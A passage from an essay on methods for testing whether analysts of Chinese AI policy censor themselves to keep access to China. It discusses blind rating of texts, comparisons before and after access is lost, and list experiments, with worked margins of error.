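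A single report can also contain judgments that deserve different levels of trust. When Concordia AI writes that political leaders have shown little interest in AI safety, it goes against its own presumed incentives, so readers have no reason to attribute the remark to fear of Beijing. Its favourable interpretation of the arms control white paper deserves more caution. Judging claims by whether they go against an organization's incentives has limits, because an organization might include mild criticism to make its favourable conclusions more believable.

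### Rating texts without knowing the author

A larger comparison would need raters who don't know who wrote each text. Researchers could collect everything analysts published in English about a few Chinese documents, such as the December 2024 pledge and CAICT's report. They would remove names, institutions and passages that identify the author, such as the list of staff's recent media appearances and events at the end of Concordia AI's newsletter. Raters who read Chinese would then score each text, while a separate team estimated how much each author would lose without access.

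Raters should compare each text with the Chinese original. They could list the main points of CAICT's report in advance, including the medium-to-low ranking and the focus on domestic values, then check which ones each analyst mentioned and how plainly. Rating general friendliness toward China would be less useful, because a friendly text may be accurate. Scoring official statements, enforcement, funding and political content separately would also keep raters from mistaking differences in definition for bias.

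The sample would have to be fairly large. If roughly half of the texts were favourable, comparing 15 texts by highly dependent authors with 15 by others would give a margin of error of about 36 percentage points on the difference in the share of favourable texts. With 100 texts in each group, it would be about 14 points, and somewhat more in practice because many texts would come from the same few authors. The researchers could include long surveys such as Concordia AI's *State of AI Safety in China*, whose 2026 edition came out in July. The series could also show how one organization's views have changed. The 2024 edition states in its executive summary that Chinese research relevant to extreme AI risks had improved substantially, with nearly 15 papers a month.

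Specialists might recognize one another's style even without names, so the researchers should ask the raters to guess each author and see how often they are right. Even if dependent authors are more favourable, this could be because they know more, or because people who believe in cooperation with China are more likely to take jobs that require access.

### Comparing work before and after access is lost

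Following the same analysts over time would remove some of these doubts. If fear of losing access has kept an analyst quiet, she should become more critical once she has permanently lost that access, while an analyst who believed what she wrote should change much less.

The comparison needs a second group of similar institutes that China has not banned, because events in China affect everyone's writing. Suppose 60 per cent of an institute's texts on Chinese AI policy are favourable before China bans its staff and 40 per cent afterwards. If the share in the second group falls from 60 to 50 per cent over the same years, only 10 of the 20 points could be due to the ban. Even those 10 points might reflect anger at the ban, or the loss of contacts who used to explain the government's reasoning, rather than a decline in self-censorship.

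Researchers also have few cases to study, since no AI safety analyst seems to have publicly lost access because of work on that subject. They might instead use China's 2021 sanctions on MERICS, comparing its papers on AI with those of other European think tanks. But some MERICS staff may have hoped that China would lift the sanctions, which would give them a reason to stay careful.

Job changes would provide more cases. A researcher who leaves an organization in Beijing for a university in Europe still knows what she knew before but has less to lose. If her first articles abroad contained criticisms based on events from her time in Beijing, that would suggest she had held them back. But she might have left because she was already becoming more critical, and her new employer may have preferences of its own. Colville's move to the Australian Strategic Policy Institute would reveal little about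 fear, because he was already writing critically about Chinese AI.

### Asking without identifying who said yes

Neither method shows what analysts privately think. Researchers can use a *list experiment* to ask about embarrassing behaviour without learning any individual's answer. They randomly divide respondents into two groups. Each person in one group sees a short list of harmless statements, such as "I attended a conference in Shanghai last year" and "I have published an op-ed," and reports how many are true, but not which ones. The other group sees the same list plus a sensitive statement, such as "I have removed a criticism of Chinese AI policy from a draft to protect my access."

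If the average is 1.5 in the first group and 1.7 in the second, the researchers estimate that 20 per cent of respondents have removed such a criticism. Someone in the second group who answers "two" does not admit to anything, because the two statements could be the harmless ones. The researchers must choose statements so that few people will find them all true, because anyone in the second group who does reveals that she has removed a criticism.

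The method works badly in a small field because the harmless statements add random variation. Suppose 100 analysts of Chinese AI safety agree to answer and the researchers put 50 in each group. If the answers in each group have a variance of 1, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is √(1/50 + 1/50), or 0.2. The 95 per cent margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 39 percentage points. An estimate that 20 per cent of analysts censor themselves would then be compatible with a true figure anywhere from zero to 59 per cent.

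Reducing the margin of error to 10 points would take about 770 people per group, or more than 1,500 in all, and probably fewer people than that study Chinese AI safety for a living. Comparing analysts who depend heavily on access with those who don't would be even harder. With 100 respondents split evenly between the two types, the estimate for each type would have a margin of error of about 55 points.

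Asking the same 100 people directly would give a margin of error of at most about 10 points, but those with the most to hide would have the most reason to lie. Long confidential interviews like Cerny and Truex's might reveal more about how analysts decide what to cut. Interviewers would still have to be careful about what they published, because the field is so small that a description of one dialogue or one deleted paragraph could identify the speaker.
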